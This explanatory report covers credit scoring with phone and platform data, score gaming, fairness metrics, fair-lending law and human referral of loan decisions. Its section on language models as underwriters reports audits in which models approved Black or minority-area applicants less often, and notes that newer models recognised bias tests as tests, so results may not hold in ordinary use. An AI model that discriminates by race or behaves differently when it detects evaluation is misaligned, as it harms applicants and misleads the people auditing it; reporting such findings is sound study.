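The most careful evidence on phone data comes from Björkegren and Grissen's *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2019). They worked with a South American phone company that invited prepaid customers to switch to monthly billing, which amounted to about $30 of credit a month. The company deliberately accepted people with good, bad and no credit records, so selective labels are less of a problem than usual. Of the 7,068 customers who switched, 11% defaulted (fell more than 15 days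 behind).

Their program listed each call, text and movement between phone masts, then counted these events by category, such as calls at each hour of the day. It summarised the counts by their average, variability, trend and rhythm. A monthly rhythm may point to a salary. This produced about 5,500 inputs without anyone reading a message or listening to a call. No single input predicted much. The strongest correlation with repayment was only 0.16 in absolute value, so the model had to combine many weak signals.

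The accuracy of the result depends heavily on the testing method. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well the model ranks customers by risk.

| Data and method | Tested on customers from the same period | Tested on later customers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau, logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| Phone, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.595 |
| Phone, random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.710 | 0.631 |
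| Phone, random forest within each week | 0.616 | 0.641 |

The high scores in the first column partly reflect events that affected everyone who joined at about the same time. The last model avoids this by learning only from differences between people who switched in the same week. Lenders always use old data to judge new applicants, so the second column is the better guide, although it comes from a single later period and shorter phone histories. The phone models scored about 0.59 to 0.64 in that column, which is modest but better than the bureau data.

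The phone data was compared with credit bureau data whose AUC of 0.565 is barely better than guessing, while the commercial scores that Blattner and Nelson tested in the United States mostly reached about 0.8. The South American result is therefore weak evidence on whether phone records would improve on a good credit file, but the records were valuable for people with no file. If the company had accepted the safer half of customers with credit records, 9.7% of those chosen using the bureau's data would have defaulted, compared with 8.3% of those chosen using the most cautious phone model. Applying the same phone-score limit to customers without credit records gave a default rate of 6.6%.

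Björkegren and Grissen studied people who spent more than average on their phones, and they measured repayment of phone bills, which may differ from repayment of cash loans. Grissen worked for a credit-scoring company while collecting the data. When the researchers deleted records to imitate lighter users, accuracy held up until spending fell to around $1 a month.

Lenders may not need to know whom a customer calls. *Enhancing Financial Inclusion Using Mobile Phone Data For Credit Scoring*, a Science Trends summary of a study, reports that the timing, variety and intensity of a person's own calls predicted repayment better than information about their contacts. Some phone-based lenders ask for far more than this call data.

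### Platform purchases

Shops, delivery apps and ride-hailing services record how often a customer orders, the payment method and the time of day. Regular orders may indicate a steady income. They can also record the customer's device, operating system and email provider, which are unrelated to any purchase. In one model described by the trade publication Open Banking Expo, these device details contributed most to accuracy, with order frequency and payment method second.

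Singhal and ElShazly cite several academic studies suggesting that alternative data can predict creditworthiness. Berg and colleagues (2020) found that details such as device type and the structure of an email address outperformed credit bureau data in Germany. Chioda and colleagues (2024) could predict the creditworthiness of first-time borrowers in Mexico from delivery-app transactions.

Such signals can be useful but hard to defend. Owning an expensive phone probably reflects wealth more than reliability, and it may also be a proxy for sex or race. Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, counts how often applicants press backspace while entering sensitive details such as their income. Applicants have no reason to think that correcting a typo could affect their credit.

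Platform data leaves out people who shop in person. It also leaves out newcomers to the platform, since predictions improve as the purchase history grows. In a household where one person places all the orders, the others have no history either.

### Approval figures from lenders

Companies that sell or use these models often publish approval rates. Kaleidofin, an Indian lender and scoring company, told Singhal and ElShazly that partners had made over 7.5 million loans using its score and that approval rates were 85–90%. It did not say what share of the same applicants an ordinary score would have approved. Only 12% of its borrowers were borrowing for the first time, so most of those loans did not bring a new person into the credit system.

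The IFC report also analyses loan data from Eshandi, a Zambian lender that automatically approves applicants who score above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2024 it approved about 850,000 loans averaging $20. Women score only 0.0006 points higher than men, which Singhal and ElShazly treat as a sign that mobile-money data can reveal reliability that older methods miss. With about 326,000 borrowers in the data, the difference is statistically clear, but it is a difference in the company's own score, not in repayment. The report also gives two figures for women's share of borrowers, 58% in its profile of the company and around 40% in the loan data.

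American vendors make similar claims. Digital lenders say bank data raises approvals and lowers defaults, according to PYMNTS's *Cash Flow Data Lets Banks See Borrowers That FICO Scores Miss*. Experian's *What Is Cash Flow Underwriting?* cites a survey the company commissioned, in which 60% of people who had been refused credit or offered worse terms believed recent banking data would have changed the outcome. The respondents may be right, but they had no way of knowing. To show that the new data widens access, a lender has to score the same applicants with and without it, then count who repays.

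### Shared phones, private people and cash

A phone-based model produces one score per account, however many people use the phone. Björkegren and Grissen point out that this need not bias scores on average if people share phones in the same way when the lender trains the model and when it uses it. But if a woman's brother makes half the calls on her phone, her score partly describes him, and if she borrows her husband's phone, she has no record of her own. Singhal and ElShazly warn that shared devices can give women lower scores even when they are good credit risks. Björkegren and Grissen found similar accuracy for men and women, with wide margins of error, but only among people who held an account and used it heavily.

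People who keep their data private can lose out even when sharing is voluntary. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit files and an average probability of default of 15%. Denise's lender breaks even at 18.75%, so it would lend to all of them. If 60 of them share their bank data and turn out to average 11%, the other 40 must average 21%, and a lender that works this out will refuse them. Some of the 40 are careful people who don't want a lender to read their bank statements, and they lose the loan because other people shared theirs.

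The German results partly fit this account. Nam found that applicants who shared data defaulted less than similar applicants who did not, which gives lenders a reason to be warier of those who don't share. But people with low credit scores were the most willing to share, perhaps because they had the least to lose.

Cash leaves gaps in almost every data source. A cleaner whose clients pay in cash may appear to have no income, and a £600 withdrawal could be for rent or gambling. Rural women who work informally often have weaker phone coverage as well as fewer recorded transactions. Lenders can also reward behaviour that only some people can show. Eshandi treats school-fee payments as a sign of responsibility, which doesn't help borrowers without children.

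### Gaming the score

Once people know what a lender measures, they have a reason to change their behavior. If a model gives higher scores to people who make frequent phone calls, a borrower can raise their score by making more calls without becoming more likely to repay, which economists and computer scientists call gaming.

It does the most damage when some people can game more easily than others. Suppose a model adds β points for each extra call a day, and a borrower values each point at 1. Making m extra calls costs her c × m² / 2 in money and bother, so the cost rises faster as she makes more. Her best choice is

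m = β / c,

and her score rises by β² / c. If c were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the lender could subtract the difference. But take β = 2, with one borrower whose c is 1 and another whose c is 4. The first gains 4 points and the second gains 1, a 3-point gap that has nothing to do with repayment. If the lender halves the weight to β = 1, the gap falls to 0.75. The useful information in the input has only halved, while the distortion has fallen by three quarters.

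In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed a method that gives less weight to inputs that people can easily change, and tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya. They made a phone app that imitated those of digital lenders, and paid people to change particular habits to learn how hard each was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of variability.

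The researchers then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to users whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the decision rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new method. But the participants were competing for small cash prizes, and someone who badly needs a loan may try harder to influence how the app classifies them.

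The usual alternative is to keep the model secret and retrain it when people learn how to game it. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also prevents honest applicants from learning what would improve their chances. Some changes in behaviour are not a problem, since a borrower who saves money to get a higher loan limit still has the savings. In a survey that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people in Kenya and Tanzania commonly gave a higher limit as a reason for saving in digital accounts.

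### What the loans do for borrowers

A lender can correctly predict that someone will repay a loan and still leave them worse off, because people sometimes repay by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere. To measure how a loan affects borrowers, researchers need to compare them with similar people who did not get one.

Kenya has been the main testing ground for this kind of lending. M-Shwari, launched there in 2012, offered small loans by phone using a simple score based on mobile-money use. By 2018, according to Björkegren and Grissen, 27% of the population had taken out a digital loan. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) compared people just above M-Shwari's cut-off with people just below it, who were otherwise much alike. About a third of those who qualified took a loan. Their households were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo an expense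 after a setback such as illness or lost work. The result may not hold for people well below the cut-off.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Nigeria that randomly approved applicants for a digital loan regardless of their credit score. After about three months, the approved group reported substantially higher well-being. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, ability to cope with shocks or women's economic empowerment, and could rule out large effects in either direction. Three months is too short to show whether debts build up over years. Elsewhere, digital loans have brought greater benefits to people who had little other access to credit and to those who borrowed for a business.

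These are average effects, and they can hide serious harm to the minority who default. In a phone survey of digital borrowers reported in *A Digital Credit Revolution* (Kaffenberger, Totolo and Soursourian, 2018), about half of those in Kenya said they had repaid a loan late and 12% said they had defaulted. In Tanzania, 31% said they had defaulted. If the lender reports the default, someone with no credit record can end up with a bad one over a loan of perhaps $20. Repeat borrowing can also hide hardship. The IFC report treats Eshandi's repeat loans to women as a sign of reliability, but some of those customers may be borrowing again because the last repayment left them short of money.

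The speed of these loans also affects default. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied a Mexican digital lender whose processing schedule made some borrowers wait longer than others for their money. Doubling the wait from ten hours to twenty cut the likelihood of default by 21%. An automated lender could add such a delay at almost no cost, but the wait would be hard on a borrower who needed to pay a hospital that night.

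## How scores produce unequal outcomes and how lenders test for them

A lender can delete race and sex from its data and still refuse one group far more often than another. Other inputs correlate with race and sex, and a model can use them as proxies. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) give postcode, type of phone and spending habits as examples in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor. They consider the practice of simply leaving out sensitive facts largely obsolete, because a model with hundreds of inputs can usually reconstruct them.

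### How a proxy works

Suppose a lender has 500 past borrowers from group A, of whom 10% defaulted, and 500 from group B, of whom 20% defaulted because they had less in savings. The lender recorded only whether each borrower lived in the north or the south of the city, not their group or savings. The north had 400 borrowers from group B and 100 from group A, and the south had the reverse. The default rate was therefore 18% in the north and 12% in the south, and a model trained on these records predicts the same rates for new applicants. If the lender rejects applicants with a predicted default rate above 15%, it approves everyone in the south and no one in the north. If new applicants resemble past borrowers, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

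Where people live has no effect on repayment in this example. It predicts default only because it is linked to group, which is linked to savings. The model's average estimates for the two groups are 3.6 points apart, compared with a true gap of 10 points, but the cut-off turns that into a 60-point gap in approvals. The lender also refuses A applicants in the north, whose true risk is 10%, and lends to B applicants in the south, whose true risk is 20%. The lender would do better to collect data on savings. Group B would still get fewer loans, but its members with savings would no longer be refused because of their address.

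Unequal approval rates can have different causes. Chhun and colleagues call any systematic difference between groups a disparity. They call it a bias if it departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy, and discrimination if the bias is unacceptable under the law or the firm's own policy. A model that uses income will produce a disparity wherever incomes differ between groups. Noisy scores for people with little credit history can add to it.

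### Machine learning and loan officers in the mortgage market

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked who gains when US mortgage lenders replace logistic regression with machine learning. They predicted defaults with both methods and used the predictions in a model of a competitive mortgage market. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new technology, and the gap in interest rates widened. However, the researchers report in a VoxEU column that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get approved for mortgages.

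Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations for the wider gap in rates. A machine-learning model might infer a borrower's race from other inputs, as in the example above, or it might simply fit the link between those inputs and default more closely. If risk climbs steeply at low incomes, a straight-line formula underestimates it there, and correcting the error with a more flexible model raises low earners' rates. They attribute most of the widening to this flexibility, so removing proxies for race would have done little to prevent it.

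Bartlett and colleagues (2022), discussed in the online textbook chapter *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared software with people. They used the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages, take on the default risk for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers have the same fee but different interest rates, default risk cannot explain the difference.

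Black and Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers of equivalent risk. A 2019 version of the study put the difference at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. It also reported that online lenders' algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders on price, and not at all in approvals. In the published version, which is less favourable to algorithms, online lenders' gaps were about the same as other lenders' on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that serves many borrowers with small deposits.

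Some researchers doubt that there is much of a price gap. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that minority borrowers with higher rates had paid less in upfront fees, which offset the difference. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* also puts cost disparities at nearly zero but finds that minority applicants are less likely to be approved than otherwise identical White applicants, even by the same loan officer. Automated underwriting is associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulations. This pattern is a point in favour of automation, because borrowers can shop around for a better rate only if someone will lend to them.

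The size of the access gap does not show how much of it comes from prejudice. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, risk factors visible in the application explain most of the difference in refusal rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Some of that remainder reflects risks that the researchers could not observe directly.

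### Three measures that conflict

The simplest test of a lender's decisions is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group approved most often. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, the ratio is 42 / 60 = 0.70. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, and lenders have adopted the same threshold. This is a rule of thumb and cannot prove or rule out discrimination by a lender.

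Another measure, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. The third is calibration within groups, which for yes-or-no decisions means that approved borrowers default at the same rate in every group.

To see how these measures conflict, take 1,000 applicants from each group and a model that is perfectly calibrated in both.

| Probability of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
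|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 420 |
| 15% | 300 | 280 |
| 40% | 100 | 300 |

The lender's cut-off is 10%, so it approves only the people in the first row. The next table shows the result, and what happens if the lender also approves some randomly chosen group B applicants at 15% to satisfy one of the other measures.

| | Group A | Group B, same cut-off | Group B, equal opportunity | Group B, equal approval rates |
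|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| Adverse impact ratio | – | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Share of people who would repay who get a loan | 64% | 49% | 64% | 68% |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 5% | 5% | 7.6% | 8% |

None of the group B columns matches group A on every row, and no better model could fix that. In any group,

share of approved borrowers who repay = (share of would-be repayers approved × share of all applicants who would repay) / approval rate.

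In group A, 88.5% of applicants would repay, and in group B, 81.7%. If the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group and the same share of would-be repayers, the share of approved applicants who repay must differ between the groups, because their overall repayment rates differ. Even a model that predicted every applicant's outcome correctly would approve 88.5% of group A and 81.7% of group B.

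The lender therefore has to choose, and Chhun and colleagues ask firms to make that choice explicitly. Someone who thinks past injustice caused the difference in default rates has a reason to prefer equal approval rates, although these leave more group B borrowers with debts they cannot repay. Someone who cares most about reliable applicants who are turned away will prefer equal opportunity.

The cut-off can affect approval gaps as much as the model does. The lender in Denise's case breaks even at a probability of default of 18.75%. If it raised its cut-off to that level for everyone, it would approve 90% of group A and 70% of group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's would rise from 0.70 to 0.78 without changing the scores.

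Lenders can calculate the adverse impact ratio from decisions alone, but to test for equal opportunity they need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. Outside mortgages, US lenders mostly lack data on race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can hide a real difference, as Bakker and colleagues showed for a commercial credit score. A lender that checks one characteristic at a time can also miss disparities. Chhun and colleagues give the example of a model that treats men and women alike overall but puts women under 25 at a serious disadvantage.

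### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well but produces smaller gaps between groups. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders look for these alternatives.

Staff first remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies from the model's inputs, and some firms sort the remaining variables into green, yellow and red lists. A separate team then measures the finished model's adverse impact ratio. If the gap between groups is large, the lender must decide how much accuracy it would give up to narrow it. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common thresholds for an alternative model. Its accuracy must be within one or two percentage points of the current model's, within the current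 model's margin of error, or at least better than that of the system the lender used before.

Next, the lender builds candidate models. Most of Black and colleagues' interviewees used "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and repeats this for each other input. A few firms build thousands of models with different settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests also comparing different types of model, such as logistic regression and decision trees, before fine-tuning any of them.

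The table shows fictional results for a lender that will accept a drop in AUC of up to 0.01. A drop of 0.01 means that the model ranks the non-defaulter as riskier in ten more of every thousand pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. Every candidate model approves the same number of people, since otherwise a model could improve its ratio just by approving more people.

| Candidate | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
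|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.70 |
| Without time at current address | 0.778 | 0.74 |
| Without share of card limit in use | 0.752 | 0.77 |
| Best of 2,000 settings | 0.776 | 0.79 |
| Reweighed training data | 0.771 | 0.83 |

The third row loses too much accuracy. Of the rest, the fifth has the best ratio, but the lender should first test it on fresh data. Testing is even more important for the fourth row, because the best result from 2,000 models is probably partly luck.

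Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training, so that the weighted default rate is the same in both groups. A case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome expected if group and default were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The 2,000 people in the earlier example include 298 defaulters, 115 from group A and 183 from group B. If group and default were unrelated, each group would have 149 defaulters, so each group A defaulter gets a weight of 149 / 115 = 1.30 and each group B defaulter a weight of 149 / 183 = 0.81. When a model is trained on the weighted cases, inferring a person's group improves its predictions much less. But the model is less well calibrated, since it will tend to underestimate risk in group B and overestimate it in group A.

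*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested such methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs. The ratio compares one group, which Alcarva defines by both ethnicity and social position, with other applicants.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
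|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

(In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever the guess succeeds.)

The more accurate model produced less equal outcomes, but most of the inequality could be removed with little loss of accuracy. The debiased model had both a higher AUC and a better ratio than plain logistic regression, so a lender replacing the old method could have improved both. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That may well be true for ranking applicants, but a lender also needs accurate probabilities. The logistic regression's Brier score, the average squared difference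 between prediction and outcome, was 0.162. If the cases used for testing had the same 15.2% default rate, giving every applicant a probability of 15.2% would have scored 0.129, which is better. The probabilities were therefore probably inaccurate even before any adjustment, and the ratios don't measure how many more borrowers would default. All the data also come from one lender.

Few US lenders would use either method, because both need information about group membership during training. Many compliance lawyers fear that this amounts to disparate treatment, which means deciding based on race or another protected characteristic. At many firms, the engineers who build a model are not allowed to see the results of the discrimination test. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the modelling team would be instructed to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm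 gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they use it to work out applicants' race.

Executives make the final decision and can reject a fairer model because of its cost. Firms often tolerate almost no loss of accuracy, and one vendor complained of modellers who would argue over a change of 0.000001 in the AUC. Another vendor pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

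### How far refused applicants are from approval

All the measures so far describe a single decision, but refused applicants often apply again. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, propose comparing how much refused applicants would have to change to get a loan. They define effort as the least demanding set of feasible changes that would move someone across the cut-off. If one refused applicant needs $200 more income to qualify and a similar applicant needs $400 more, comparing only approval rates will not reveal the difference.

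Using mortgage data, the researchers found that refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the model passed the usual fairness tests. They then added a penalty for unequal effort to the model's training. A simple version that treats each change separately cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Another version, which allows for knock-on effects such as extra income also reducing the applicant's debt ratio, cut it by more than 90%, but accuracy fell more and expected losses rose.

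The measure is useful for checking whether the reasons a lender gives for a refusal offer everyone a realistic way to be approved later. It is flawed as a target because the average covers only people who are refused. Suppose two refused women need another $200 and $400 a month to qualify, an average of $300. If the lender approves the first, the average rises to $400, although one woman is better off and the other is no worse off. The result also depends on how difficult each change is assumed to be, and another $200 a month is much harder to find on a care worker's wage than on a manager's.

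### Language models as underwriters

LLMs raise a different problem because the lender does not control what they learned about race before it adopted them. Researchers test these models by giving them pairs of applications that differ only in a racial cue.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested language models on real US mortgage applications. When the application stated the applicant's race, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap averaged 8.5 percentage points, rising to 13.3 points among applicants with low scores. Names and cities that suggested race also produced gaps, and the pattern was similar across eight models. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in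 interest rates by about 60%.

Newer models look better in some tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference between racial groups. However, the lending test used only 12 basic profiles, and the study could have missed a small penalty when models ranked applicants side by side. The models also identified obvious bias tests as tests nearly every time, so good results on them may not carry over to ordinary use.

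In the most recent audit, *Hidden in the Reasons*, published in November, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. Each model received every application twice, once with the original area's details and once with those of a mostly White area of similar income in the same city region. Three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in decisions but gave more reasons for refusing the minority-area version. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

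These results conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues used models much smaller than the leading ones, and their prompt stated the minority share of the area's population, a far stronger cue than a name. They also tested only applications that real lenders had refused, so the results may not hold for stronger applicants. But the two mortgage audits do disagree about whether anti-bias instructions work. A prompt that works on one model may fail on another, so a lender would have to repeat the test for each model and each prompt.

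Even equal decisions may not show that a model is fair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, examines open models that approved applicants equally whatever their names. The models still represented race internally, and the researchers could reverse many decisions by amplifying that signal. Small amounts of further training could also make a model discriminate, so a lender that adapts an open model to its own data should test it again afterwards.

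Lenders are more likely to use an LLM to read documents than to decide who gets a loan. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that the LLM's biases may still affect the decision when a scoring model relies on its output. Its mistakes can also do harm. In DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), a test of routine mortgage tasks, the best general-purpose model got 77.1% of answers exactly right. An article on the website of Tidalwave, a mortgage software company, describes picking specific transactions out of a bank statement as a particular weakness. Such an error could delay an application or count against it before any scoring model runs.

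### The fight over disparate impact

US law has long distinguished disparate treatment from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender could be liable for disparate impact without intending it. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met in a less harmful way. This test is the main legal reason lenders search for alternative models.

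The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact. Supporters of the rule can point out that the effects test came from regulators' interpretation of the Act. They also argue that the test pushes lenders towards racial balancing. The same concern was behind President Trump's executive order of April 2025, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact.

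Opponents reply that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, as Black and colleagues note, and that a regulator cannot change what a statute means. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center represents them, and its statement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), says that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-based products. The suit also challenges new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and the narrowing of a ban on discouraging applications.

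The rule still forbids proxies that a lender designs or uses to favour or harm a group. But a machine-learning model can build a proxy from dozens of seemingly neutral inputs without anyone intending it, and the effects test was the part of Regulation B that covered such cases. Mortgage lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws can apply to other loans, so the change matters most for credit such as car loans and credit cards in states without their own rules.

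Regulators' examinations may matter more than the text of the law. Black and colleagues' interviewees said that these examinations pushed firms to test their models far more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". According to Cooley, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has dropped disparate impact from its guidance and is deferring its fair-lending examinations.

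New Jersey has gone the other way, adopting a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025 that covers home lending and automated decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also objects that the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

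As early as 1995, the federal regulator of credit unions put the burden on lenders to show that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). Machine learning makes that burden heavier, because a lender that has tested 5,000 models cannot rule out that the next one would have been fairer. But the lender has the data and the model, and a refused applicant has neither, so few applicants will succeed if they must find the alternative themselves.

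The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids, and that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument is weakest when a lender drops an input that adds little accuracy, as in the second row of the fictional search, because the lender scores every applicant by the same formula. It is stronger against separate cut-offs for each group. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported on it on 4 September.

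## When to pass a credit decision to a person

A lender can let its model decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a member of staff. Lenders call this referral, and researchers say the model "abstains" or "defers". Referral keeps most of the speed and low cost of automation. Whether a person's review improves the decision depends on which cases the lender refers and what the reviewer can find out.

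### How a system declines to decide

The simplest method uses two cut-offs. A lender might approve applicants whose probability of default is below 8%, refuse those above 15%, and refer everyone in between to a person. Lenders can also refer cases by fixed rule, such as when the loan is large or the income on the form does not match the payslip. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, gives examples of things a risk analyst might notice that a system might miss, such as a change in income because of parental benefits, or a property that could secure the loan.

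Researchers have produced a good deal of theory about when a model should defer, but according to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), lenders and other users still lack practical guidance on where to put the two cut-offs. It is easy to put them in the wrong place. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability of default p is

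H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the probability of default is 0% or 100%, and peaks at 1 when it is 50%. If a lender referred every case with an entropy above 0.8, its staff would see applicants with a probability of default between about 24% and 76%. A lender with a cut-off of 10% would refuse nearly all of them anyway. Its staff would never see applicants near the cut-off, because entropy at 10% is only 0.47.

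Prediction sets let a lender choose the cut-offs by error rate. The lender gives each past borrower whom the model did not train on a surprise score, which is one minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome. A borrower with a 20% probability of default scores 0.20 if she repaid and 0.80 if she defaulted. The lender then finds the limit that 90% of the scores fall within. For a new applicant, it keeps each outcome, "repays" or "defaults", whose score is within the limit. If one outcome remains, the software decides. If both or neither remain, a person decides.

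The set contains the true outcome for about 90% of applicants, if they resemble the past borrowers. But this is an average, and a model can reach it by doing well on the many people who repay and badly on the few who default. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested the method on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22.1% of whom defaulted. The sets contained the true outcome for only 57.7% of the defaulters. Calculating separate limits for defaulters and repayers raised this to 90.3%.

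Suppose those limits are 0.85 for defaulters and 0.30 for repayers. The set then includes "defaults" when p is at least 15% and "repays" when p is at most 30%. Between 15% and 30% it includes both, so the lender refers those applicants to a person. For a yes-or-no outcome, this kind of prediction set is therefore another way of choosing two cut-offs.

In the Taiwanese data, referral cut expected losses by 13.6% compared with a single cut-off tuned to the same costs. Singh and colleagues assumed that a review cost half as much as mistaking a good customer for a defaulter, and that missing a defaulter cost ten times as much as that mistake. Across all 15 of their data sets, most of which had nothing to do with finance, the version designed to control costs referred 71.9% of cases. At that rate, a lender would still need people to review most applications. The savings disappeared if reviewers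 were wrong more than about 18% of the time. That is a demanding standard for predicting default, since a reviewer who expected every Taiwanese customer to repay would have been wrong 22.1% of the time.

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model learns to answer "insufficient evidence" as well as yes or no. It can then identify an incomplete case directly, but somebody first has to label enough past cases as incomplete.

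### What a review is worth

Suppose a loan earns the lender $600 if the borrower repays and loses $5,400 if she defaults. The expected profit is

(1 − p) × $600 − p × $5,400 = $600 − $6,000p,

so approval pays when p is below 0.10. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.12. The lender would lose an average of $120 on each, so without a review it refuses both.

One applicant has a thin file, so the lender's estimate of her default risk is noisy. Her true probability of default is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.20. If a review reveals which it is, the lender can approve her at 0.04, for an expected profit of $360, and refuse her at 0.20, for a profit of zero. The average expected profit is $180, so a review that costs $60 leaves the lender $120 better off. The other applicant has a thick file, and his true probability is either 0.11 or 0.13. The lender would refuse him in both cases, so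 a review is worth nothing.

The general rule is to refer a case when

average profit if the lender decides after a review − expected profit if it decides now > cost of the review.

The rule can also favour reviewing someone the lender would otherwise approve. If an applicant with an estimate of 0.08 is equally likely to be at 0.02 or 0.14, the lender expects to make $120 by approving her straight away and $240 by reviewing her first.

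Cut-offs, entropy and the prediction sets described above treat the two applicants with a probability of 0.12 alike because they use only that probability. To tell the two apart, a lender has to estimate how far a review would move the probability. It could ask staff to review a random sample of applications, including both thin and thick files, and record what they find.

So far the rule counts only the lender's money. Suppose wrongly refusing an applicant, meaning one whose true probability is below the cut-off, costs her $400 because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The table shows what a review is worth for four applicants, each with an estimate of 0.12.

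| Equally likely true probabilities | Worth to the lender | Worth including the applicant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 or 0.20 | $180 | $380 |
| 0.07 or 0.17 | $90 | $290 |
| 0.09 or 0.15 | $30 | $230 |
| 0.11 or 0.13 | $0 | $0 |

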